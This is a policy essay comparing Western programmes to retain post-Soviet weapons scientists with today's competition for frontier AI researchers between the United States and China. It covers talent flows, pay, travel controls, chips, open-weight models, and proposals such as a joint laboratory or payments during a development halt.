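Boeing wanted Russian help with aerodynamics and lighter materials because it was worried about Airbus. In August 1992 it signed an agreement for a Moscow research center. Anatoly Bratukhin, the ministry official who signed for Russia, said the center would "strengthen our engineers and keep them in Russia", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Plans to Open Moscow Research Center* (1992). The center opened in 1993, and Boeing added a design center in June 1998. The design center's first job, given to engineers from Ilyushin, a Soviet-era aircraft maker, was to redesign a part of the 777's overhead bins so that most of it could be made from a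 single piece of aluminum.

The number of people working for Boeing in Russia grew for almost two decades. In 1998 the company had 40 contracts that kept about 300 specialists employed at Russian institutes (Boeing 1998). It had about 650 people on contract in 2001 (Boeing 2001), and its design center alone had over 1,250 engineers in 2010 (Boeing 2010). By the end of 2011 Boeing had more than 2,000 scientists, programmers and engineers in Russia, who helped design the 787. This was its largest operation outside the United States.

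Sergei Kravchenko, who ran Boeing's Russian business, gave the fullest account of the company's effect on emigration in a *Q&A* with The Moscow Times. Half the people in his old laboratory at the Academy of Sciences had emigrated, and others had become bank programmers or taxi drivers. He took the job hoping that a few dozen scientists would stay. Some Russians who had made careers in Canada, the United States and Australia later came back to work for him. But critics in Moscow accused him of "internal emigration", meaning that he was taking Russia's talent without moving anyone to Seattle. Others called Boeing's center a spy operation.

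Kravchenko answered that the engineers remained Russian citizens, paid Russian taxes and learned things "which they can apply to Russian programs as well". This argument helped his case in Moscow but was awkward in Washington. Boeing never paid scientists individually, so its money went through the institutes that the ISTC had tried to bypass. The company said in 1998 that the contracts let institutes "maintain their skills base". An institute that kept its aerodynamics team to work for Boeing also kept it available to the Russian air force. Unlike a grant program, though, Boeing needed the work, and it would have had reason to hire these engineers even if nobody had worried about proliferation.

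### Intel and the weapons town

Of the foreign companies, Intel came closest to hiring the people the nonproliferation programs were meant for. In 1996 Oleg Syutin set up a software laboratory in Nizhny Novgorod whose core staff came from Sarov, the closed town formerly called Arzamas-16. The laboratory took orders from several firms until 2000, when its staff of about 50 joined Intel. A second group stayed in Sarov and wrote compilers and mathematical software for Intel, on contract until 2003 and then as employees. Most of them were established engineers who had worked at the nuclear weapons institute.

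Intel moved the Sarov group of more than 100 people to a technology park outside the town's fence, partly because its American staff had trouble visiting, according to Evertiq's *Intel opens R&D Centre in Russia*. Evertiq also reported that Intel planned to increase the staff tenfold within three years. Instead, Intel closed the office, in 2011 according to the memoir. East-West Digital News' *Sarov technopark* gave as reasons the cost of running an office with so few people and foreigners' continuing difficulty in getting in. According to the memoir, engineers used to a secret state institute also found Intel's corporate culture hard, and Intel moved their projects to other cities after the 2004 deal.

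The American company Intel gave former weapons engineers full-time civilian jobs for at least eight years, whereas the ISTC had about 1,200 part-time grant holders at the same weapons laboratory in the mid-1990s. But Intel closed the office for business reasons when Russia was again spending heavily on weapons. An engineer who lost his job there could have returned to the weapons institute, and no known clause in Intel's arrangements discouraged this.

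The younger group in Nizhny Novgorod did much better, and the site grew to more than 1,000 people by 2021. Its staff helped start OpenCV, a widely used free library for computer vision. Some left to found Itseez, which Intel bought around 2016. That team then developed OpenVINO, which makes neural networks run faster. Few of these people had been weapons scientists. Many were in their twenties when the laboratory began, and Intel trained them.

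### Who hired them after 2022

Boeing suspended work at its Moscow design center within a week of the invasion, when it employed more than 1,000 engineers there, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Suspends Moscow Engineering Center and Halts Support to Russian Airlines*. Airbus closed its center of 200 engineers, at first temporarily, according to Cargo Facts. In December Boeing's head of engineering strategy said of the Moscow center, "Right now, it's gone." The Columbian reported that Boeing had helped about 100 of its engineers and their families leave Russia for jobs elsewhere in the company. Boeing sent the work to other countries, including India, and began setting up centers in Poland and Brazil.

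Intel suspended its Russian business in April 2022, when it had 1,200 employees there. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Russia reports zero revenue in 2023* reports 788 employees at the start of 2023 and one at the end. Mind.ua's *Intel sells its largest centre in Russia, condemning the war* says that two remained and that Intel sold the Nizhny Novgorod office.

Some of these people went abroad. Others joined Russian firms or Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that the United States has placed under trade restrictions. A month after the invasion, Fortune (2022) quoted an analyst who said the upheaval could make it easier for Huawei to recruit Russian AI engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is Still Operating and Hiring in Russia*, summarizing a Forbes report, later said that Huawei had expanded its Russian research institute by two-thirds since the pandemic and hired people from departing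 Western companies, including Siemens. Its Russian research budget was about $1 billion a year, according to one unnamed person close to the company. The Intel memoir's author had also moved to Huawei.

In the 1990s, Western governments feared that unemployed Russian specialists would go to work for a third country. After 2022 some specialists did so without leaving Russia, by joining Huawei. The danger was different because they were chip and software engineers, not weapons designers working for North Korea. But Western companies had spent two or three decades training these people, so Huawei could hire engineers who already knew how a leading American company worked. Foreign companies can keep expertise from moving elsewhere only while they stay, and the war that made Russian expertise most sensitive also drove them out of the country.

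### Microsoft in Beijing

Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in November 1998, five months after Boeing opened the Moscow design center. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee was its first director, and it was renamed Microsoft Research Asia in 2001. It hired researchers from Chinese universities and from abroad, and took in several thousand student interns over the following decades. China had no equivalent of the unpaid Soviet weapons scientists, but it had very good computer science graduates whom Microsoft wanted to hire. Few employers in China did research at their level at the time, and they often left for American universities.

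Many alumni became leaders of Chinese technology companies:

- Zhang Yaqin, the laboratory's second director, became president of the search company Baidu.
- Wang Jian built Alibaba's cloud computing business.
- Tang Xiaoou co-founded SenseTime, and Yin Qi, a former intern, co-founded Megvii. Both companies became known for facial recognition.
- Jiang Daxin, who also held senior engineering jobs at Microsoft, founded StepFun, which develops large language models.

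After Microsoft, Google announced an AI center in Beijing in 2017, and Amazon opened an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2018. Roxanne Heston and Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University counted more than 60 AI laboratories run by large American technology companies worldwide in 2020. Most of the laboratories were outside the United States, but most of the companies' AI staff were inside it, so a count of laboratories exaggerates how much AI work the companies had moved abroad.

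American companies have since cut back in China. In May 2024 Microsoft offered to relocate some 700 to 800 China-based employees in cloud computing and AI. IBM closed its Chinese research and development operation that August, affecting more than 1,000 people, and Amazon announced in July 2025 that it was closing the Shanghai laboratory. Microsoft kept its Beijing laboratory, but according to a New York Times report of January 2024, researchers there could not work on quantum computing or facial recognition and were not among the teams with early access to GPT-4.

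### Did Microsoft train a rival or keep access to one?

Critics argue that Microsoft gave China expertise it could not have gotten from documents, because the laboratory's alumni had learned to run research at the highest level by working alongside people who already knew how. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory's researchers had also written papers with academics from a university run by the Chinese military.

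Defenders reply that the same talent would have developed anyway, and that Microsoft and the United States got much of the benefit. ResNet, a 2015 method from the Beijing laboratory that made it possible to train much deeper neural networks, is a good example. Microsoft published it, and the idea is now part of almost every large AI system, including American ones. The laboratory also let Microsoft see what Chinese researchers were working on. Some of its leaders moved to the United States, including Harry Shum, a former director who went on to run AI research for the whole of Microsoft.

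The later careers of the four researchers who developed ResNet show why both sides can cite the same laboratory. Kaiming He went to Facebook in the United States, while the other three joined Chinese companies. The method was open to everyone, so any advantage China gained lay in the researchers' skill and judgment. Such tacit knowledge was hard to move out of Soviet weapons institutes, but here the people who held it could change jobs within the same city.

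Microsoft chose students who were likely to succeed, so a list of famous alumni cannot show whether its laboratory built up a rival. The natural test is to compare the interns with applicants who only just missed a place, as Ganguli did with the Soros grants. If the interns later founded many more Chinese firms, the laboratory built up a rival. If both groups did equally well, it mostly found talent that already existed. The test should also record where each person would have gone otherwise. A student who might have settled in California but took a job at Microsoft in Beijing is a loss to the United States, even if the laboratory taught him nothing. Kravchenko's critics in Moscow had made the opposite complaint about Boeing.

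Microsoft's Beijing laboratory probably made the most difference in its first 15 years, when few Chinese companies did research at that level. DeepSeek, the Chinese firm whose models surprised American competitors in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, who had not trained in a foreign laboratory. That is only one firm, but it suggests that closing the Beijing laboratory now would slow China less than not opening it in 1998 would have.

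The recent closures could provide better evidence. If most of the people who lost jobs at IBM and Amazon joined Chinese AI firms, the laboratories had been keeping them from a rival, and closing them had the same effect as Boeing's and Intel's departures from Russia. If most went abroad, the closures moved expertise out of China. The share of Microsoft employees who accepted its relocation offer would similarly show how many preferred keeping their jobs to remaining in China. Boeing's experience in Moscow suggests that many would stay, although its engineers had to leave during a war and Chinese engineers in 2024 had good local employers to choose from.

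## How frontier AI expertise differs from weapons expertise

An AI researcher who loses a job at an American laboratory in China can usually find a Chinese firm that will pay well for the same skills, whereas a Soviet missile designer in 1992 could become a trader or consider an offer from North Korea. Western grants helped Russian scientists mainly by replacing wages that had stopped, and few AI researchers are in that position. AI expertise can also spread without anyone changing jobs, because a trained model is a file that other people can run.

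### How many people, and where they go

The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 people, about 40 percent of those with papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The share working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. If the sample is typical, about 10,400 of the people with 2025 papers worked in China, which is near the low end of the ISTC's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 core weapons researchers in Russia.

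Someone who has published at NeurIPS can't necessarily build a frontier model. Many authors are students or professors without access to enough chips, and some of the best engineers publish little. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution found 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, only 31 of whom had worked on all seven. Among both NeurIPS and DeepSeek authors, a small group probably matters far more than the total.

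*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. This seems to conflict with Johnston and Zegart's finding that 70 percent of DeepSeek's authors with international careers had ended up in China. But Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better evidence of how many leave the United States, though it is small and excludes people who arrived after 2019.

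China has gained more from researchers who never left. In Ma and Yang's sample, 69 percent of researchers with a first degree from China worked there, up from 57 percent in 2022, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The study attributed this to better opportunities at home and obstacles to entering the United States. At DeepSeek, 145 of the 271 authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace had worked only at Chinese institutions.

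World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* reports the same study's finding that in 2025 the United States had a net inflow of 2,145 AI researchers and China a net outflow of 1,729. These figures seem to compare where people studied with where they now work, however long ago they moved, so they probably don't measure one year's migration. About 57 percent of the sample, or some 5,900 people, took their first degree in China, and about 4,200 worked there, a difference of roughly 1,700. China can therefore show a net outflow while its position improves. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* also noted that recent American visa restrictions and research cuts may not show in the data yet.

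The few who do go back can matter a great deal. Among the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* also lists Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind who took over ByteDance's model research team, Seed, in 2025, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. Zinberg's argument about five specialists going to Iran or Libya applies here too, because these men would barely change a count of all the researchers who moved.

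### Pay and the companies behind it

Pay in Chinese AI is high but very uneven. In Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, Max Xiao, who runs a recruitment firm for AI companies, said that some new PhDs from top universities receive packages worth 3 million yuan (about $445,000), mostly not in cash, while the great majority earn 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($45,000 to $74,000) in cash. These are one recruiter's impressions, but recruiters have little reason to play down the headlines, as he did. For senior people, a Korean news report by 최 (2026), *보수 상한철폐*, gave an average of 132,796 yuan a month in early 2026, or about $235,000 a year, citing a Chinese business magazine.

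*ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) relayed a Chinese report that Guo Daya's pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. A vice president of a ByteDance company denied this, saying that everyone on the Seed team received cash and options on the same standard terms (Yicai Global, 2026). He did not say how much Guo would earn.

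Companies pay this much because their other costs are so large. A Chinese startup founder, quoted under a pseudonym in World Journal's *AI浪潮 中國頂大博士 年薪可達數百萬*, said that Alibaba had invested nearly $10 billion in its stock of AI chips. If one new employee raised the useful output of those chips by a tenth of a percent, that would be worth about $10 million, more than twenty times the 3 million yuan package.

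American salaries are still a problem for Chinese recruiters. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, spent an average of about $203,000 per employee in 2025, while OpenAI advertised base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000 before stock. (World Journal gave no currency for MiniMax, but the comparison implies dollars.) A person familiar with Seed said the team tried to beat offers from OpenAI or Anthropic by 50 percent. Many candidates still preferred the American companies, partly for the chance to work on the most advanced models. 최 reported that top researchers cared more about computing power, technical direction and their immediate boss than about salary. The Russian biologists who turned down Iran's $5,000 a month also had reasons other than money.

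AI companies are less financially secure than their salaries suggest. Xiao pointed out that many make no money and are valuable because investors believe in the industry's future. Moonshot, for example, had raised more than a billion dollars by late 2025. If investors lost confidence, thousands of researchers might lose their jobs within months, which would be the closest parallel to Russia in 1992. Even then, most of them could write software for banks, carmakers or online shops, whereas a warhead designer's skills had few civilian uses.

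### Who may travel

China now treats some AI researchers much as it treats nuclear scientists. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times in May 2026, reported that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected.

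Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow the Chinese government, according to InfoCom, to stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they have broken export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. Officials had become more worried about losing technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that began in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

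China's controls may work better than Russia's did, because China has a written rule and a government with the money to enforce it, whereas the engineers who set out for North Korea in 1992 broke no Russian law. The restrictions could still backfire by giving ambitious young engineers a reason to leave before they are important enough for anyone to stop them.

After 1991, Washington wanted Russian weapons specialists to stay in Russia, but it gains when a Chinese AI researcher moves to California, and Beijing is trying to prevent such moves. Yet the United States also refuses visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions in China's program to combine military and civilian research, so it turns away some of the people Beijing wants to keep.

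### What is in print and what is tacit

The Energy Department could not get résumés for the Russian scientists it was paying. Johnston and Zegart could trace the careers of most DeepSeek authors because the company prints their names on its papers. Anyone trying to identify specialists in Chinese AI therefore starts with names and career histories that GAO's auditors lacked, although a list of authors doesn't show who did the essential work. DeepSeek also describes its methods in those papers and releases its models.

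Published papers leave out a good deal. ByteDance would not need to outbid OpenAI for experienced researchers if it could learn everything they knew by reading. But this unpublished knowledge seems easier to acquire than it was in weapons design. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares advertisements from leading laboratories in China and the United States. The American laboratories asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience and the Chinese ones for 1.6. The gap is partly because the paper counts campus recruitment as zero years, and the average among Chinese advertisements that named a figure was 3.4. The Chinese government also presses universities to find jobs for their graduates, so a low requirement doesn't prove that beginners are good enough.

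Tacit knowledge still gives experienced AI researchers an advantage, but probably a shorter-lived one than weapons designers had. Chinese companies that recruit heavily from universities have produced models not far behind the American ones, while India needed about twenty years to fly a cryogenic engine after its government funded the project. Part of the reason may be that a software team can see the result of an experiment within days, but a rocket team has to build an engine first.

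### Chips, data and power

A physicist who knew how to design a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and an AI researcher needs chips. Sheehan and Zhuang thought the United States had a major lead in access to the most advanced chips, and American export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy from Nvidia, the main supplier. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories were still asking for engineers who could use Nvidia's software, although ByteDance also wanted people with experience of Chinese chips. Z.ai, another Chinese company, advertised that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, but that model was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest. The researchers' best guess was that Chinese laboratories often used domestic chips to run models but rarely for the main training of large ones.

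As with bomb material, a government can try to control chips without knowing what any particular scientist is thinking. Chips are harder to control, though, because companies buy them in large numbers for ordinary business and rent them out to others. An AI expert who moved to a country without them would lack equipment he needed, like a Makeyev engineer in Pyongyang before North Korea had the right machine tools.

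Big data centers also need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. DeepSeek has advertised a data center job in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot have been hiring people to build or buy their own centers. Data is the least restrictive of the three, since much of the text that companies train on is public. But Sheehan and Zhuang thought that Google's and Meta's larger worldwide audiences gave American firms insights into users that Chinese firms lacked.

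### How AI spreads without anyone moving

Companies can publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone with suitable chips can run and adapt it. The nearest Soviet equivalent is the sale of a finished missile, but a missile maker could sell each missile only once, while a company that releases weights keeps its own copy and can't recall the others. Users get the model's abilities without understanding how its makers trained it or becoming able to train the next one, so open weights spread capability faster than expertise.

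Chinese companies reach foreign customers mainly by releasing open-weight models. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese and all open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That ranking covers only one group of customers, but larger American businesses use Chinese models too. Fortune (2026) reported that Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the coding company Cursor had built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi. Price is a large part of the reason. A million tokens of output, about 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

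The gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in September 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's own account. On that evidence the best open model was about a fifth behind, a gap that matters mainly to buyers who need the best system. Stanford University's annual AI report, which Fortune (2026) covered in April, found that China had nearly closed the gap with the United States on Arena, a ranking of chatbots where the best American model had led by more than 300 points in May 2023. That finding compares countries, not open and closed models.

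A thief can also take the weights of a closed model. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs in the 1940s, but their government still had to build factories and train people before it could use the designs. A stolen model works as soon as someone runs it on enough chips. Paying researchers more would do little to prevent this, and the company's security matters more, since an outsider can break in and an insider may act out of conviction, as Klaus Fuchs did.

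Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't require the original model's weights or the people who made them. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. Distillation is a little like copying a missile engine from a purchased example, as North Korea apparently did, but it requires no foundry or machine tools. The resulting model usually resembles the original only in part, but distillation can still save a rival much of the time and money the first company spent. Keeping that company's researchers in their jobs does not prevent this.

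### Expertise moving into the systems

AI companies also say that their models now do some of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies were measuring themselves and had products to sell, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's system completed successfully.

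If these claims are even partly true, they weaken the comparison with Soviet institutes, whose skills were hard to move because teams held them. If a model can do some of a research team's work, anyone who obtains the model gains some of the team's ability. People would still matter, since both companies say that humans supervise the work or set its priorities. But a company could expand its research by buying chips instead of hiring researchers, and a policy aimed only at researchers would miss that expansion.

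AI may also supply weapons knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025) argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff that a nuclear program needs. This could happen without any company intending it, because developers make their models good at mathematics, coding and science for paying customers, and some of that ability carries over to weapons work. Alexander Montgomery, another scholar of proliferation, expects a smaller effect because states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programs. In the past, complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed them down. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states already have people who can use it.

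Their reply is more convincing for calculations than for workshop skills. A model might help an engineer choose a design, but it could not machine the parts or produce the explosive material for him. Allison and Herzog also built a numerical model of the contest between states that hide nuclear programs and the agencies that look for them. They chose its starting values themselves, 50 for detection and 20 for concealment, and present the model as a way to organize the argument, so it doesn't show how likely the danger is. If they are right, though, a country that once needed someone like Danilenko might get part of his advice from an open-weight model, which no government could block with travel restrictions.

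### Where the Soviet case helps

| Feature | Soviet weapons specialists | Frontier AI researchers | Soviet case as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who matter | A few thousand among tens of thousands | Small groups inside a few companies | Good |
| Pay | About $100 a month, often late | Mostly $45,000 to $74,000 a year in China, far more at the top | None |
| Employers | A state that could not pay | Companies that live on investors' money or other businesses | Weak, unless funding collapses |
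| Travel | State controls, with gaps | State controls, now including some families | Good |
| Publication | Mostly secret | Many papers and some complete models | None |
| Tacit knowledge | Years of practice in teams | Valuable, but new graduates learn it fairly quickly | Weak |
| Other inputs | Bomb material, machine tools | Chips, electricity, data | Good |
| Spread without people | Drawings and parts, hard to use alone | Released, stolen or imitated models | Weak for theft, none for the rest |
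| Machines that replace specialists | None | AI systems that do part of the research | None |

The ratings are judgments, and the one for tacit knowledge is the least certain, because the companies with the best models publish the least about how they build them. The grants in Russia worked mainly through pay, and the two cases differ most on pay. They are more alike on travel controls and scarce equipment, but in Russia those depended on governments, and grants to scientists did not change them.

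## Could inclusion payments keep rival states' AI expertise from spreading?

Several writers want American and Chinese AI researchers to work together, but few of them aim to keep expertise from spreading. Payments to a rival's researchers could serve three aims that people often confuse. They could slow the rival's own AI development, stop its expertise from reaching third parties such as a hostile state or an armed group, or employ researchers who lose their work because governments agree to halt frontier AI or a company fails.

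### Which aim resembles Russia in 1992

Inclusion payments are a poor way to slow a rival's AI research. They give researchers a reason to stay where they are and they keep teams together, just as American grants helped Russian weapons institutes recruit young staff. A government that wanted fewer good researchers in China would have to hire them away, which would take visas more than grants.

The main aim in Russia was to keep expertise from third parties, and the Russian government at least claimed to have the same aim. The Chinese government, by contrast, promotes sharing AI. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries and presented it to developing countries as an alternative to dominance by a few American companies, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Chinese companies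 also publish their model weights. A grant to a researcher at Alibaba would change neither policy. Washington would have to pay the companies or the state to limit sharing, as it paid Russia to stop selling rocket technology to India, and that case involved only one seller.

Researchers who lost their jobs in a halt or a crash would most closely match the Russian scientists of 1992. Their income would stop suddenly, their own government would want them to stay, and foreign laboratories would be looking for them. A halt is the better parallel because it would stop every company at home from using their skills, while countries outside the agreement could still offer them jobs. When one AI company fails, its competitors can hire the staff.

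No government has agreed to a halt. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause, while President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Until there is a halt or a crash, the Russian grants are a weak precedent.

### A joint laboratory

The most ambitious proposal is an AI lab run jointly by the U.S. and China. Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, argue for it in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary at the Institute for Law and AI. They warn that the country that comes second in an AI race could face annihilation in a war, so a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack before it is too late. They think disarmament won't work because a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose its civilian benefits, whereas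 a country that cuts its warheads can spend the savings on schools and hospitals.

Their solution relies on models costing almost nothing to copy. The leader could let the other country catch up at any moment by handing over its model. A promise alone isn't credible, since either country could keep a better model secret. So they propose that the two governments merge the best people from, for example, OpenAI and DeepSeek into one laboratory, "OpenSeek", and put their national AI investments into it. The laboratory would offer the highest pay in the field. Each country would get its own version of the same model and about half of the computing power for running it.

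Goldstein and Salib want parity between the two countries, so they call leaks between the researchers "a feature" rather than trying to prevent them. The laboratory might still help with nonproliferation, since it would gather many of the people a third country would most like to hire, and both governments would want to guard it. But it would also train people who could leave, as Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing did.

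The plan's main weakness is that it only shifts the credibility problem. Each government would have to believe that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory, staffed by people trained at OpenSeek. Inspectors could look for the big data centers that a rival laboratory would need, but two governments able to agree on such inspections would already have much of what the joint laboratory is meant to achieve. Most American AI investment also comes from private companies, which would have to agree to the merger.

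### A project that neither side can run alone

Roach wants to copy the space station's physical interdependence in AI and other very large projects, and suggests joint infrastructure, shared datasets, and staff with credentials in both countries. The legal basis for such cooperation has been shrinking. The United States and China signed a science agreement in 1979, but its five-year extension of December 2024 covers only work between the two governments and leaves out AI.

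The record gives his proposal a good deal of support, because the station partnership outlasted both the payments and the invasion of Ukraine. But AI is much easier to divide than a space station. A partner that left the station would lose the use of its own half, whereas one that left an AI project could take a copy of the model and the people who trained it. Engineers would have to create mutual dependence deliberately. They could, for example, encrypt the model's weights and give each government only part of the key, so that none could run the model alone. Even then, the researchers would take home what they had learned.

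### A project of democracies that pays outsiders to hold back

The philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for an international project to develop AGI starts with allies. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a research note he describes as work in progress, models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that ran the first worldwide satellite communications network.

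The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter for making chips. Members would ban large training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, but big decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. China would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse, but it could join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

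The proposal includes something close to an inclusion payment. A country that stayed outside would be "in good standing" if it verifiably trained no model using more than 10^27 operations without permission and launched no cyberattacks on members. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Members would cut off AI-related trade with outside countries that were not in good standing.

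The strongest argument for this design is that it needs no trust between Washington and Beijing at the start. The project could begin with countries that already share secrets, and it would give the others a reason to stop racing. But the reward looks small for China. The project would reserve 10 percent of its equity for countries in good standing, split half equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would get just under 1 percent of the project. In return, China would have to give up building its own frontier models and rely on a project in which the United States could outvote everyone else on most questions. The promise about sovereignty might be worth more to Beijing than the equity, if Beijing believed it.

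The benefits would go to governments and investors. The Chinese researchers who lost their jobs under such a bargain would get nothing directly, though they most resemble the Russian scientists.

### Keeping the rival out

American policy follows the opposing argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced chip Nvidia may sell to China is the H200, which is not its best. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries' data centers.

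Washington has also been organizing its allies. The Standard's Hong Kong editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains that has grown to 26 signatories since December 2025. The Chinese organization had grown to 37 members by then. Neither bloc is very cohesive, and Kazakhstan belongs to both.

The case for exclusion is serious. Chip controls don't depend on a rival's consent or on guessing which scientists might defect. People can't unlearn what they learn in a joint laboratory, and the conditions the United States put on its payments to Russia did not stop missile help to Iran. China may be close enough for a little help to matter. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US,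 China plan AI incident channel*.

However, exclusion serves only the aim of slowing China. It gives Chinese companies no reason to stop publishing models that anyone can download, and it would do nothing for researchers who lost their jobs. It also encourages China to make its own chips. Trump conceded this on 20 November, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). Bessent reported that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own supply, though he thought Chinese chips were many years behind.

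### What it would cost

Suppose a halt put 10,000 AI researchers in China out of work, about the number of NeurIPS authors the Carnegie Endowment counted there. Suppose also that a fund paid them roughly what they could earn elsewhere, so that money alone would not tempt them to accept an offer from abroad.

| Group | People | Yearly pay each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |
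| Senior researchers | 900 | $235,000 | $212 million |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | $60,000 | $540 million |
| Total | 10,000 | $85,000 on average | $852 million |

The two lower rates come from recruiter and press reports of Chinese pay. The $1 million rate is a guess, well above the best packages for new PhDs and far below what the biggest stars reportedly earn. The table leaves out computing, which researchers would need if the fund wanted them to do real work.

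A senior scientist who worked full time at the ISTC's rates would have made less than $5,000 a year. The average payment here is about 18 times that, or nine to ten times after adjusting for American inflation. Even so, the total is less than half of what Meta agreed to pay for one company, Manus, so several governments together could afford it.

The calculation for leaks is the same one used earlier for the ISTC. A leak here means a researcher who goes to work on frontier AI in a country outside the halt. The calculation assumes that the money cuts the share of researchers willing to do this by 13 percentage points, the gap Ball and Gerber found between Russian scientists with and without Western grants.

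| Share of willing people who would act in a year | Leaks averted | Cost per leak averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 × 0.13 × 0.001 = 1.3 | $655 million |
| 1% | 13 | $66 million |
| 10% | 130 | $6.6 million |

If 0.1 percent of scientists would otherwise have leaked their expertise, the ISTC's projects cost about $67 million for each leak averted, and averting a leak in AI would cost about ten times as much at the same rate. The rate is probably higher for AI researchers, though, because changing employers is normal in their field and breaks no taboo. One percent seems more realistic, but nobody has measured it.

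The 13-point gap probably overstates how much payments would help with AI researchers. Part of it came from differences between the scientists who won grants and those who didn't, and the scientists in the survey were poor. Idled AI researchers could find other work more easily, so a fund that paid everyone would spend most of its money on people who would have stayed anyway. A smaller fund for those without a comparable offer would be much cheaper. It would also prevent fewer leaks, but the reduction should be proportionally smaller than the savings, because people with no other prospects are the most likely to leave.

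The fund might not have to match foreign offers either. Most of the Russian biologists whom Iran tried to hire stayed at home, although its best offers were far above ISTC pay. If Chinese researchers were as reluctant to leave, paying them half as much might be enough, which would halve the cost per leak prevented.

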